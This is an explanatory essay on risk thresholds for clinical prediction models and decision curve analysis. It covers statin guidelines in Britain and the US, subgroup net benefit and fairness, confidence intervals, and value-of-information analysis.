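If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, w is 1, and the threshold for a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks is 0.01/0.10, or 10%. At that risk, the drug lowers the chance of a heart attack from 10% to 9%, and this one-percentage-point gain exactly offsets the 1% chance of the side effect. If the drug prevents 20% of heart attacks, the threshold falls to 5%. For a patient who minds the side effect half as much, the threshold for that same drug is 0.01 × 0.5/0.20, or 2.5%.

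| Share of heart attacks prevented | Side effect as bad as a heart attack | Side effect half as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 2.5% |

Researchers can estimate r and h from trials, but w depends on the patient's values. Halving w changes the threshold as much as doubling the drug's effect.

Real figures for statins suggest that patients weigh more than side effects. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, has estimated that if 1,000 people with a ten-year risk of 5% take a statin, about 20 will avoid heart disease or a stroke, as Pulse Today reported. About 50 would have had one without the drug, so r is roughly 40%. According to NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), about 16% of people on high-intensity statins report muscle pain, but the drug is the likely cause in only about one in 12 of these cases,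 so h is about 1.3%. A patient who thought muscle pain a tenth as bad as a heart attack would have a threshold of about 0.3%, and most middle-aged people have a higher risk than that.

Someone who turns down a statin at a risk of 5% must therefore mind something else, such as the daily tablet, the blood tests or becoming a patient while feeling well. They are treating these burdens as at least as bad as a 2% chance of heart disease or a stroke. That view is reasonable, and no trial could disprove it. They may also overestimate how common muscle pain is.

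### Harrell's case for separating the two tasks

In *Classification vs. Prediction*, the biostatistician Frank Harrell (2017) argues that estimating a risk and choosing an action are separate tasks. A model that outputs "treat" or "do not treat" does both, so its developers have already decided how bad each kind of mistake is. Harrell compares this with a weather forecast. He would rather hear the chance of rain than be told that it will rain, so that he can decide for himself whether to accept the slight nuisance of carrying an umbrella.

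A "treat" label also goes out of date if statins become cheaper or safer. Someone then has to revise the rule behind the label, but a patient's predicted risk of 8% doesn't change. The predicted risk also shows the doctor how likely a mistake is. An untreated patient whose risk is 10% has a 10% chance of having the event, which the label "low risk" would hide.

Doctors often object that they must eventually treat or not treat, so a model may as well give them a yes or a no. Harrell replies that when the risk is middling, the best choice is often to collect more data, and that many decisions are reversible. A doctor can start a drug at a low dose and change the dose later. Statin treatment is easy to reverse, since a patient who dislikes the tablets can stop. If the decision must be a yes or a no, Harrell thinks people should make it at the point of care, where they know what each outcome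 is worth, and not in a data analysis.

He accepts automatic classification for tasks such as reading printed letters, where each character has one right answer and there is very little noise. But in heart disease, two people with identical records can easily have different outcomes.

This argument against building a cut-off into a model is convincing, but it is less helpful on who should choose the cut-off in the clinic. Harrell assumes that the people there know how much they value each outcome, which may be too much to expect in a short appointment.

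### Three myths about risk thresholds

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, reach a similar position by rejecting three common beliefs.

The first is that risk groups are more useful than a continuous risk. Doctors who use groups treat everyone in a group as if they had the same risk, and may treat two patients with nearly identical risks differently because a cutoff falls between them.

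The second myth is that a statistician can calculate the best threshold from the data. Wynants and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that predicts before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They estimate that 95% of women with a missed cancer would die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is found and treated. They also estimate that 5% of women who have an unnecessary operation would suffer severe complications. The benefit of finding a cancer is therefore 80 percentage points, 16 times the harm of an unnecessary operation, which puts the threshold at 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. The threshold that produces the fewest errors in their data is 31%.

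Their results show that among 1,000 women, of whom 410 have cancer, doctors using a threshold of 31% would miss about 49 cancers and operate unnecessarily on about 89 women. At 6%, they would miss about 8 cancers and operate unnecessarily on about 230 women. The higher threshold produces about 100 fewer errors in total, avoiding about 140 unnecessary operations but missing about 41 more cancers. If one missed cancer is as bad as 16 unnecessary operations, those 41 cancers are as bad as more than 650 unnecessary operations. A statistician who minimises total errors assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the two kinds are equally bad.

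Wynants and colleagues reject the third belief, that the threshold is part of the model. They point out that a doctor would normally require a higher predicted risk before invasive surgery than before a magnetic resonance scan. Long waiting lists are another reason for a higher threshold, because an unnecessary referral delays someone who needs the appointment. Wynants and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report a model's performance at several thresholds.

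They think a continuous risk, given as a percentage, is most useful when doctor and patient decide together, or when the model separates patients poorly. Couples who have difficulty conceiving, for example, can benefit from an estimate of their chance of pregnancy even if the model discriminates only moderately well. Where a guideline has a threshold, the doctor can show the patient their own risk beside it and discuss the options. Both of these uses are assistive. In an emergency there is little time for discussion, so a directive model that ties risk groups to advice works better.

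Two of the researchers, Ben Van Calster and Ewout Steyerberg, also wrote the 2019 guide with Vickers. The guide and the paper on myths are compatible, because the guide is about recommending a model and the paper is mostly about choosing a threshold.

### The British threshold

Under the NICE guideline, doctors should offer atorvastatin, a common statin, to people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 10% or more according to QRISK3, a British prediction model. NICE proposed lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% in 2014, after generic versions had brought the price down, according to The Pharma Letter's *UK's NICE calls for more people at risk of CVD*.

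When NICE revised the guideline in 2023, the evidence showed that statins were also cost effective for people with a risk below 10%, but the committee kept the threshold. It had audit data showing that only 60% of people with a risk of 20% or more, and 50% of those with a risk of 10% or more, were on lipid-lowering treatment. It expected even fewer people below 10% to want a statin, and thought doctors would prevent more disease by increasing uptake among people at higher risk.

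The British threshold therefore reflects a judgement about where doctors should concentrate their efforts, not the risk at which a statin starts to do more good than harm or becomes worth the money. A patient with a risk of 8% who concluded from the guideline that a statin was not worth taking would have misunderstood it.

NICE says doctors should offer a statin to patients whose risk is above 10%, but the patient decides whether to accept it. If the patient declines, the doctor should record the choice and advise them to have their risk reassessed in future. Below 10%, doctors should not rule out a statin if the patient has an informed preference for one or if the score may underestimate their risk. Above or below the threshold, the decision should follow a discussion of benefits and harms.

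In practice, doctors offer a statin to a patient at 12% risk, while a patient at 8% may have to ask for one. Doctors should also prioritise people for a full risk assessment if their existing records suggest a risk of 10% or more. Someone at 8% may therefore never have the conversation that could help them form an informed preference.

### The American thresholds

In March 2026, a new guideline on unhealthy levels of fats in the blood replaced the 2018 one and gave American doctors new thresholds. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) recommends that doctors now estimate risk with a set of equations called PREVENT. White's *Updated Guidelines on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) lists four bands of ten-year risk: low (under 3%), borderline (3% to under 5%), intermediate (5% to under 10%) and high (10% or more). According to Guideline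 Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), the guideline supports starting drug treatment from the borderline band upwards.

The old bands began at higher risks, which *A fibrosis-informed refinement of the intermediate-risk stratum for statin allocation* gives as 5%, 7.5% and 20% in the 2018 guideline. But much of the change corrects the predictions. The previous equations overestimated risk by 40% to 80%, according to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, and PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower. A person who scored 7.5% on the old equations might score about 4% on the new ones with no change in health.

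Guideline Central gives two further reasons for starting at 3%. First, doctors would recommend considering a statin to about as many adults as they would with a 5% threshold on the old equations. This avoids disruption, but it does not show that the old threshold was right. Second, statins brought a net benefit in trials where at least 3% of people would have an event within ten years. This is a better reason, although someone must still decide how many side effects are as bad as one heart attack.

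The guideline's writers also wanted some people to start treatment earlier. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* explains their argument that the harm from cholesterol builds up over time, so doctors should not wait until a patient's short-term risk is high. PREVENT estimates risk over both 10 and 30 years.

HealthDay's *More Than Half Of US Adults Should Be Offered Statins, Study Says* (2026) reports an estimate by Timothy Anderson and colleagues that 87.5 million Americans aged 30 to 79, nearly 57% of that age group, are eligible for a statin under the new guideline. About 21.5 million of them are newly eligible. HealthDay's *87.5 Million U.S. Adults Now Eligible for Statins Under New Guidelines* (2026) reports that the newly eligible have an average ten-year risk of 3.1%, compared with 6.1% for people to whom doctors would already have recommended treatment. Anderson called the choice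 for newly eligible people "a preference-based decision".

*Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* instead found that statin recommendations would fall slightly in MESA, an American cohort study, if doctors did not fully consider other risk factors. The two results probably differ because many of the newly eligible people in the national estimate have a low 10-year risk but a high 30-year risk.

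The risk score does little to distinguish between older patients, because nearly all of them qualify for statins. HealthDay reports that 94% of people in their seventies are eligible, compared with 11% of those in their thirties. For a 75-year-old, the discussion about preferences therefore matters more than the score.

The British 10% is not directly comparable with the American 3% or 5%, because the tools use different equations and do not count exactly the same events. *Risk thresholds for soft versus hard cardiovascular disease outcome models*, a cost-utility analysis for Chinese adults, shows how much the choice of events can matter. It tests thresholds of 10% to 20% for a model of one set of outcomes and 5% to 15% for a model of another, so that each model would classify a similar share of people as high risk.

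Experts within one country can disagree too. Wynants and colleagues note that in 2013 the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology lowered the threshold for using statins to prevent cardiovascular disease, and that the US Preventive Services Task Force later set a higher one.

### Asking doctors what they would regret

A doctor can prescribe statins for years without putting a number on their own threshold. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, propose finding it with two questions. The doctor rates, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret not giving a treatment the patient turned out to need, and how much they would regret giving one the patient turned out not to need.

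If the answers are 60 and 30, the doctor considers the first mistake twice as bad as the second, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 60/30), or 33%. Regret replaces benefit and harm in Pauker and Kassirer's formula, and the curves are identical to ordinary decision curves. Tsalatsanis and colleagues argue that the questions are easier than the standard methods for measuring preferences, which take longer and can give biased answers.

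They then compare the doctor's threshold with the decision curve to see whether that doctor should use the model. They suggest this for cases where no strategy is best across the whole range of reasonable thresholds, which is where the 2019 rule is least helpful.

They also ask how large a loss the doctor could tolerate. In one example, a model is the best strategy for a doctor whose threshold for prostate biopsy is 20%, but its advantage over biopsying nobody is worth less than one cancer found per 100 men. If the doctor can tolerate a loss of that size, the two strategies count as equal and the doctor need not use the model, although standard decision curve analysis would still favour it.

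The questions seem less suitable for statins than for biopsies. If the first mistake is rated 100, rating the second 5 gives a threshold of about 5%, and rating it 10 gives about 9%. Few people could reliably distinguish a 5 from a 10 on a 100-point scale, yet the difference would decide whether many patients took a statin. The first question is also hard to answer for a preventive drug. After a heart attack, nobody can know whether a statin would have prevented it, since statins prevent only about two in five heart attacks.

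### When the threshold belongs to the doctor

Patients can answer the regret questions too, but Tsalatsanis and colleagues assume that the doctor decides. They describe two imaginary doctors considering a prostate biopsy. One answers 50 and 10, which gives a threshold of about 17%, and the other answers 70 and 60, which gives 46%. A man with a predicted risk of 20% would have a biopsy if he saw the first doctor but not if he saw the second, even though his risk and wishes were the same.

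The 2019 guide acknowledges that doctors differ in how readily they intervene. This is a serious problem for the view that researchers should report the risk and leave the threshold to clinicians, which is appealing because patients differ. Wynants and colleagues add that doctors' judgements tend to differ from patients' views, and that patients' views ultimately matter more. If thresholds vary mainly because doctors differ, a common threshold could be fairer, and it would at least be open to criticism.

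The two doctors are invented, so the example does not show how much real thresholds vary. The audit figures that NICE cites give only indirect evidence. They show that 40% of people at a risk of 20% or more were not on treatment. If everyone had been offered a statin and made an informed choice, most of these people would have had very high thresholds. But NICE does not know whether they declined a statin, stopped taking it or were never offered one, so the figure could reflect patients' values or doctors' habits.

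Showing patients their risk and asking what matters to them would help to separate the two. Doctors might still not act on the answer, and trials would need to test how they respond to a displayed risk.

### When patients share a budget

Personal thresholds are hardest to defend when one patient's treatment uses up something that another patient needs. For a company with a similar limit, a fixed advertising budget, Harrell recommends ranking customers by their probability of buying and advertising to as many as the company can afford, starting at the top. The company does not need to label anyone a buyer or a non-buyer.

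A health service could rank patients in the same way, and its budget would then determine the threshold. But patients differ in what they want, whereas a company wants only sales. The ranking would put a person at 11% risk who hates taking tablets ahead of a person at 9% who dreads a stroke, even though the person at 9% might gain more from a statin.

Letting people decline solves part of this problem. Patients whose threshold is higher than the common one can refuse the drug, which leaves more money for others. But a patient with a lower threshold is asking other people to pay, so the health service has a reason to limit how far below the common threshold it will go. To set that limit, it has to decide how much to pay for a given improvement in health. Wynants and colleagues would also count costs to society, such as lost work, and would do this analysis only after researchers have validated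 the model.

The limit is not very restrictive for statins, because the drugs are cheap and NICE found them cost effective below 10%. The case for a common threshold is much stronger for specialist appointments with long waiting lists, where seeing a low-risk patient sooner makes someone at higher risk wait longer.

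## Two groups of patients with different thresholds

Thresholds can also differ because the same intervention is riskier for some patients. Older patients are more likely to die from an operation, so a surgeon may reasonably want a higher predicted risk before operating on them. A surgeon who treats mostly older people might then find that higher threshold on the horizontal axis of a published decision curve and choose the model whose line is highest there. Kerr and colleagues give an example in which a surgeon who does this chooses the wrong model.

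### One population curve and two groups

The population in the example has two groups, S1 and S2. The right threshold is 40% for patients in S1 and 60% for those in S2. The two available models have almost identical decision curves for the whole population, with model I slightly ahead at most thresholds.

| Net benefit | S1, at a threshold of 40% | S2, at a threshold of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Model I, read from the population curve | 0.202 | 0.140 |
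| Model I, within the group | 0.202 | 0.140 |
| Model II, read from the population curve | 0.196 | 0.134 |
| Model II, within the group | 0.143 | 0.191 |

Anyone reading the population curves would choose model I for both groups, by a margin of only 0.006. Model I is better for S1, but by 0.059, or 59 correctly treated cases per 1,000 patients, while model II is better for S2 by 0.051.

The reason is that net benefit depends on how many patients with and without the disease have predicted risks above the threshold. Model I's predicted risks have the same distribution in S1 and S2, so its population curve is correct for each group. Model II's predicted risks have different distributions in the two groups, which could happen if, for instance, it relied on a blood marker that was informative in S2 but not in S1.

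At 40%, the population curve also includes the patients in S2, although nobody would use that threshold for them. If the groups are the same size, model II must have a net benefit of about 0.249 in S2 at 40% to raise the average to 0.196. Similarly, the curve at 60% includes the patients in S1, where a net benefit of about 0.077 lowers the average.

### Why the example troubles both camps

The example counts against publishing the curve and leaving the choice to clinicians, because a doctor who knows the right threshold for S2 and reads the plot correctly still chooses the worse model.

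This is just as much a problem for the 2019 rule, under which researchers recommend a model that is best at every reasonable threshold. Suppose reasonable thresholds run from 40% to 60% and model I's line is slightly higher throughout that range. Researchers would recommend model I for everyone, and S2 would lose the equivalent of 51 correctly treated cases per 1,000 patients. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* says that preferences cannot change such a recommendation, but this is true only if the patients with each threshold resemble the population used to calculate the curve.

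At any one threshold, the population's net benefit is the average of the groups' net benefits, weighted by group size. A model can therefore have the highest population net benefit at every threshold and still be a poor choice for one group.

This can happen even when the groups share a threshold. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, give an example using SCORE2, a European model that predicts the risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. They take the model's net benefit from a published validation study and assume that doctors start a cholesterol-lowering drug at a predicted risk of 3%. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, the net benefit of using SCORE2 is 0.00092 higher than that of treating everyone. It is 0.00345 higher in women but 0.00160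 lower in men.

Hoessly's condition implies that the men whom SCORE2 placed below 3% had an event rate above 3%. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the model is poorly calibrated. Recalibrating it separately for men and women should solve the problem, since a model that is well calibrated within a group cannot do worse for that group than treating everyone or no one. Wang and colleagues chose the 3% threshold because it produces a conflict between the sexes, so the example is not evidence against using SCORE2.

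Recalibration might not settle a choice between two models, because both could be well calibrated in each group while one discriminated better in S1 and the other in S2.

### When one curve is enough

Kerr and colleagues give the conditions under which a doctor can read a group's net benefit from the population curve. The disease must be equally common in every group. Predicted risks must also have the same distribution in each group as in the whole population, both among patients with the disease and among patients without it.

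They consider these conditions strong, and think that groups with different thresholds probably also have different distributions of risk. This is hard to dispute for age, because being older makes surgery more dangerous and raises the risk of many of the diseases that surgeons treat.

But thresholds can differ for reasons unrelated to risk. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking one curve across a range of thresholds assumes that a patient's threshold is independent of how well the model performs at that threshold. Two 60-year-old men with the same PSA level may differ only in how much they dread a biopsy. If dread is unrelated to cancer and to the model's accuracy, the men with a threshold of 15% are like a random sample of all the men, and the population curve at 15% is right for them as a group.

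This defence works only for some preferences. A man whose father died of prostate cancer may want a biopsy at a lower predicted risk than other men would, and he is also more likely to have the disease. Researchers can draw separate curves to look for differences by age or sex, but they can rarely do so for family worries or a fear of needles, because few validation studies record them.

### Reading the curve for one person

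Kerr and colleagues advise against using the curve for a single patient with a personal threshold, because they do not consider net benefit well defined for an individual. Net benefit describes what happens to a population when doctors follow a treatment policy. A net benefit of 0.14, for example, is a balance of true and false positives over many people, whereas one patient either has the disease or does not.

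In the 2019 guide, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg likewise call decision curves a research tool. They say their examples of individual patients, such as the man with school-age children, are only for teaching.

Kerr and colleagues also write that the curves are not useful if every patient has a personal benefit and cost. This seems too strong. If personal thresholds are unrelated to risk and to the model's accuracy, the curve still shows which model has the highest net benefit for people with a given threshold. A researcher choosing between models can use that, even though it does not determine any one patient's treatment.

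### Adding up benefit across groups

When groups have different thresholds, Kerr and colleagues recommend a separate decision curve for each. In their example, doctors would use model I for S1 and model II for S2. A hospital that can install only one model must weigh the gain in one group against the loss in the other.

If the groups are the same size, the average net benefit is 0.171 for model I and 0.167 for model II. Model I appears better on this average, which assumes that treating a patient with the disease does as much good in S1 as in S2. Net benefit is measured in units of B, the benefit of treating one case. Its derivation assumes that B and C, the harm of an unnecessary intervention, are the same throughout the population, but two groups with different thresholds must differ in B, C or both.

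Model I is ahead by 0.059 in S1, and model II is ahead by 0.051 in S2. Model II would therefore be the better single model if B, the value of treating a case, were at least 16% higher in S2 than in S1.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues give a more extreme example. One group, with a threshold of 10%, has little to gain from a preventive drug and little to lose from taking it unnecessarily. The other group, with a threshold of 11%, is frail, so the drug could save their lives or seriously harm them. The thresholds are almost the same, but a useful model for this population is one that works well in the frail group. An average that weights both groups equally would not reflect this.

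Different values of B can cause problems even when the thresholds are identical. Wang and colleagues imagine two equally large groups and score quality of life from 0 to 100. In group 1, treatment raises the score of a patient with the disease from 34 to 94, a gain of 60 points, and lowers a healthy person's score by 4 points. In group 2, the gain is 45 points and the loss is 3. The gain is 15 times the loss in both groups, so both have a threshold of 1/16, or 6.25%.

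Half of each group has the disease. A model correctly identifies 98% of the healthy people in both groups, but it finds 90% of the cases in group 1 and 98% in group 2. Compared with treating everyone, its net benefit is 0.0173 lower in group 1 and 0.0227 higher in group 2, so its average net benefit is higher. But quality of life falls by 1.04 points per person in group 1 and rises by 1.02 in group 2, so treating everyone is slightly better overall. The difference is tiny, and the example proves only that the option with the higher average net benefit can produce a lower quality of life.

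Reversals of this kind can occur only if the model is better in some groups and worse in others. In that case, with two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ and net benefit differences Δ₁ and Δ₂, the critical ratio of B in group 1 to B in group 2 is

K = −(n₂ × Δ₂)/(n₁ × Δ₁).

For SCORE2, with men as group 1, K is 0.00345/0.00160, or about 2.16. Treating everyone would be better overall if giving the drug to people who would otherwise have an event did more than 2.16 times as much good in men as in women. Wang and colleagues measure this good by the share of events that the drug prevents. In a meta-analysis, cholesterol-lowering drugs reduced major vascular events by 28% in men and 15% in women. The ratio is 1.87, so SCORE2 remains the better choice. This conclusion is not very secure, because if the reduction in women were 12%, the ratio would be 2.33 and treating everyone would be better.

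If doctors can treat men and women differently, then on these figures offering the drug to all the men and using SCORE2 for the women would be better than either answer.

### What a full decision analysis would need

Supporters of a single curve can reply that it was never meant to settle such cases. The 2019 guide leaves those cases to a formal decision analysis of patients' preferences.

This can work, but asking patients only for their thresholds is not enough. Some researchers have calculated the area under the net benefit curve, weighting each threshold by the share of patients who hold it. As Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out, this assumes that a correctly treated case is worth the same to every patient, so thresholds differ only because unnecessary treatment harms some people more. If the harm were the same for everyone and the benefit varied, a different model could rank first.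 Researchers therefore need to know the size of the benefits and harms as well as their ratio.

It also needs true and false positive rates for each group. Averaging the population curve over patients' preferences would repeat the mistake in the example of S1 and S2, even if the researchers had asked about those preferences carefully.

### How much evidence to ask of a small group

Separate curves require more data. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2017) responded to Kerr and colleagues on this point in *Decision curves, calibration, and subgroups*. Wang and colleagues summarise the letter as arguing that researchers should have compelling evidence before they draw different conclusions for different groups, and that they should start with the whole population because data within groups are often limited.

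This caution is justified. In the earlier example of 100 men, one biopsy result was enough to change which strategy was best at a threshold of 10%. If researchers divided those men by age and family history, they would find differences between the groups by chance alone.

Van Calster and Steyerberg also co-wrote Wang's 2026 paper, which gives more weight to subgroups. It treats the population curve as a reasonable starting point when the estimates for groups are imprecise, but recommends separate curves for groups that are large or in which earlier evidence suggests that treatment works better or worse. Small minority groups may also deserve their own curve for fairness, even if they hardly affect the average.

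Wang and colleagues contrast this with a drug trial, where the average effect is still a valid average even if the drug works better in some patients than in others. When the value of treatment varies between patients, a population's net benefit can favour the wrong strategy for that population. Subgroup results therefore matter more for a prediction model than for a drug, although this does not make small samples any more reliable.

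### Separate curves in studies of fairness

Fairness researchers have adopted the idea for a different reason, to check whether a model benefits some groups less than others. The review *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) recommends assessing net benefit and calibration in each subgroup, as well as overall discrimination.

*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025) includes separate curves for a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. At the first of three stages, the model was better than treating everyone across all patients when the threshold was between 10% and 50%. Among patients already exposed to opioids, the useful range was narrower and began at a higher threshold. Prolonged use was more common in this group, and treating everyone is hard to improve on when an outcome is common. A doctor who relied on the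 overall range could therefore use the model for opioid-exposed patients at thresholds where it did not benefit them.

Ordinary net benefit can show which strategy is best within a group, but it is a poor way to compare how well off different groups are. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it does more damage where the disease is common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore propose a measure that starts from the share of people without the disease:

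subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit,

where π is the group's prevalence and λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment removes. A value of 1 means that nobody bears any burden from the disease, and a value of 0 means that everybody has it and nobody receives treatment.

They tested the measure on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, using models that predict type 2 diabetes within five years. People with a predicted risk of 15% or more would join a diet and exercise programme. Without any programme, the scores, multiplied by 10,000, were 9,801 for white people and 9,380 for Asian people, who develop diabetes more often. With a model that included ethnicity, the scores rose to 9,808 and 9,435, and the gap between the groups shrank by 48 points.

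Leaving ethnicity out of the model lowered the Asian group's score by 32 points, more than half of what the group had gained. This model underestimated the group's risk, so fewer of its members who would develop diabetes reached the threshold. Sending a random 5% of people to the programme also narrowed the gap, by 25 points, but only by making both groups worse off. A smaller gap alone therefore does not show that a policy is fair.

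Adding groups together is still a problem with the subgroup measure. Wang and colleagues note that the measure treats the difference between a healthy person and an untreated patient as equally large in every group. If diabetes does more damage in one group than in another, the combined score can still favour the wrong model.

Researchers can choose the best model for each group when there is enough capacity for everyone, but when capacity is limited, a health service has to decide whose threshold to raise. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined this for lung cancer scans, where the normal threshold was 1.5% but only 3% of people could be scanned. They varied the thresholds separately for the most deprived fifth of people and for everyone else, and kept the combinations that could not be improved for the deprived group without lowering the overall benefit. Across these combinations, the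 deprived group's score varied by 4.2 points per 10,000 people, while the overall score varied by only 0.8. A health service could therefore give the most deprived people a lower threshold than everyone else with little loss of overall benefit.

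## Deaths after a heart attack, and recommending a model on uncertain data

Decision curves from small groups are uncertain, and so are those from a whole study population, which is only a larger sample. A model may do better than treating everyone because two or three patients happened to survive. The researchers then have to decide whether to recommend a model whose advantage could be due to chance.

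Researchers usually report a p value for a drug trial, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing. They also report a 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. Several statisticians have worked out how to calculate both for net benefit. Vickers, Van Calster, Wynants and Steyerberg (2023) think neither should determine whether doctors use a model.

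### Choosing a bus

They imagine a statistician who has to take one of two buses to catch a train. In the past, the downtown bus arrived in time on 70% of trips and the crosstown bus on 67%. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points in favour of the downtown bus to 7 points in favour of the crosstown bus, and the p value is 0.6. The statistician should still take the downtown bus, because it is more likely to get there in time and there is no third option, even though these data don't prove that it is better.

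A lead of half a percentage point would be enough, because a decision analysis is meant to have already weighed benefits against harms. Such an analysis can also compare several options at once, such as the four in the study of the PCPT and Sunnybrook calculators, whereas a significance test compares two.

The statistician might still write down the journey time for next week. Vickers and colleagues think this is the proper role of uncertainty, to help researchers decide whether to collect more data. Suppose that a biopsy model has the highest net benefit at every reasonable threshold, but the confidence interval for its advantage includes substantial harm. They would ask for another validation study but recommend the model in the meantime, because doctors can't postpone biopsy decisions until that study is published.

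### What a significance test would demand

Their main example is an invented study of 600 men, a quarter of whom have high-grade prostate cancer. The model has an AUC of 0.76 and almost perfect calibration. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to sparing 9 in every 100 men a biopsy without missing any cancers, but its confidence interval just includes zero, and the p value is 0.058.

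The p value is 0.0052 at a threshold of 15% but 0.8 at 7.5%. Low thresholds are the hardest to test because using the model and biopsying everyone then lead to different decisions for very few men. Researchers would need four or five times as many men for reasonable power at 10%, and about 12,000 men at 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 would be too few. Comparing two similar models could require millions of men.

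These numbers show that requiring statistical significance would leave the model "unproven" almost indefinitely, whichever strategy was really better. Meanwhile doctors would go on biopsying everyone, although the best estimate favours the model. The numbers do not show that the model helps a man with a threshold of 7.5%. Vickers and colleagues add that people have often used calls for further research to avoid a decision, most notoriously on tobacco and pollution.

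They still want good statistical evidence for the model itself, and would distrust a model if the confidence interval for its AUC included 0.5. They also say that a decision analysis of two drugs should include only drugs that have worked in trials. This concession weakens their position a little. If a drug has to pass a significance test before anyone compares its expected benefit, a sceptic can ask why a new model should be held to a lower standard.

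### Starting from current care

Kerr, Marsh and Janes (2019) argue in *The Importance of Uncertainty and Opt In vs. Opt Out*, an editorial on Capogrosso and Vickers's survey, that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty. They recommend confidence intervals but do not prescribe how policymakers must use them in every case. They consider the intervals especially important where the current policy is to treat no one, because a model would then expose people to an intervention they would otherwise have avoided.

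Marsh, Janes and Pepe (2020) give a formula for the interval, which they say can help show whether a marker deserves further research, lacks clinical potential or needs more data. Pfeiffer and Gail (2020) derive intervals for three study designs and apply them to breast cancer. Vickers and colleagues object that neither paper explains what to conclude from a given interval. This criticism is fair if the methods are meant to guide action, but a reader can still learn from an interval how little a small study has established.

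Kerr and her co-authors also want the comparison to match current care. The usual decision curve starts from treating no one and measures the benefit of opting high-risk patients in. Where doctors already treat everyone, a model would instead opt low-risk patients out, as Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Models for Opting Out of Treatment*, propose. The gain then comes from patients without the disease who escape treatment (true negatives, TN), and the loss from patients with the disease who miss it (false negatives, FN):

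net benefit of opting out = TN/N − (FN/N) × (1 − pt)/pt.

This equals the model's ordinary net benefit minus that of treating everyone, divided by the odds at the threshold. The two kinds of curve therefore rank strategies identically at any threshold, but on this one zero represents treating everyone.

The change matters most for confidence intervals. On an ordinary decision curve, the interval around a model's line shows the uncertainty in its advantage over treating no one. If doctors currently treat everyone, they need the interval for the model's advantage over doing that. They can't get this by checking whether the intervals around the model's line and the treat-everyone line overlap, because a sample that happens to contain few cases lowers both lines together.

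### A lead of one patient in 500

In *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), including Vickers and Wynants, worked through a case where the lead is very uncertain. They used data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, published in 1993. Statisticians often test new methods on these data, so the figures illustrate a calculation and are not advice for today's patients.

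The researchers used data from the 17,796 patients outside the United States to build a model that predicts death within 30 days. Its predictors included age, blood pressure, pulse and the severity of heart failure. They then validated it on 500 patients drawn at random from the 23,034 in the United States, to imitate a study of ordinary size. They assumed that more aggressive treatment is justified when the risk of death is above 2%. This means that failing to give it to one patient who will die is as bad as giving it unnecessarily to 49 who will survive.

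The model's AUC was 0.847. Its net benefit was 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone. The confidence interval for the difference of 0.0020 ran from −0.0050 to 0.0055.

*Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up using the same model and set-up, gives counts that show how thin this lead is. Of the 500 patients, 43 died. The model put two of them below the 2% threshold, along with 147 of the 457 survivors, so using it instead of treating everyone would spare 147 survivors the aggressive treatment and withhold it from two patients who died. At this threshold, 49 spared treatments count as much as one death correctly flagged, so 147 count as much as three. Subtracting the two missed deaths leaves a lead of one per 500 patients, or 0.0020.

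If the model had given one more of the patients who died a risk below 2%, its lead would have been exactly zero. On the opt-out scale, the same lead is 0.098, or 98 fewer unnecessary treatments per 1,000 patients. This figure depends on the same two missed deaths, though it seems more impressive.

### What certainty would be worth

Value-of-information analysis estimates how much better the decision would be, on average, if researchers had more data. Sadatsafavi and colleagues begin with perfect information, where researchers would know the true net benefit of every strategy.

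They draw 500 patients at random from the 500 in the sample, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. This resampling, called the bootstrap, produces a version of the data that could plausibly have arisen. They calculate the net benefit of the model and of treating everyone in the new sample, and treat these values as the truth. If the model still comes out best, the gain from knowing the truth is zero. If treating everyone comes out best, they record how much net benefit they would have gained by switching to it. They repeat this 10,000 times and average the gains.

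| Resample | Model | Treat everyone | Best strategy | Gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0830 | 0.0801 | Model | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0936 | 0.1010 | Treat everyone | 0.0074 |
| 3 | 0.0787 | 0.0784 | Model | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0704 | 0.0654 | Model | 0 |
| Average of all 10,000 | 0.0694 | 0.0674 | Model in 75.9% | 0.0005 |

The average gain is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). With E for the average over the resamples and zero for treating no one,

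EVPI = E[max(0, NB model, NB all)] − max(0, E[NB model], E[NB all]).

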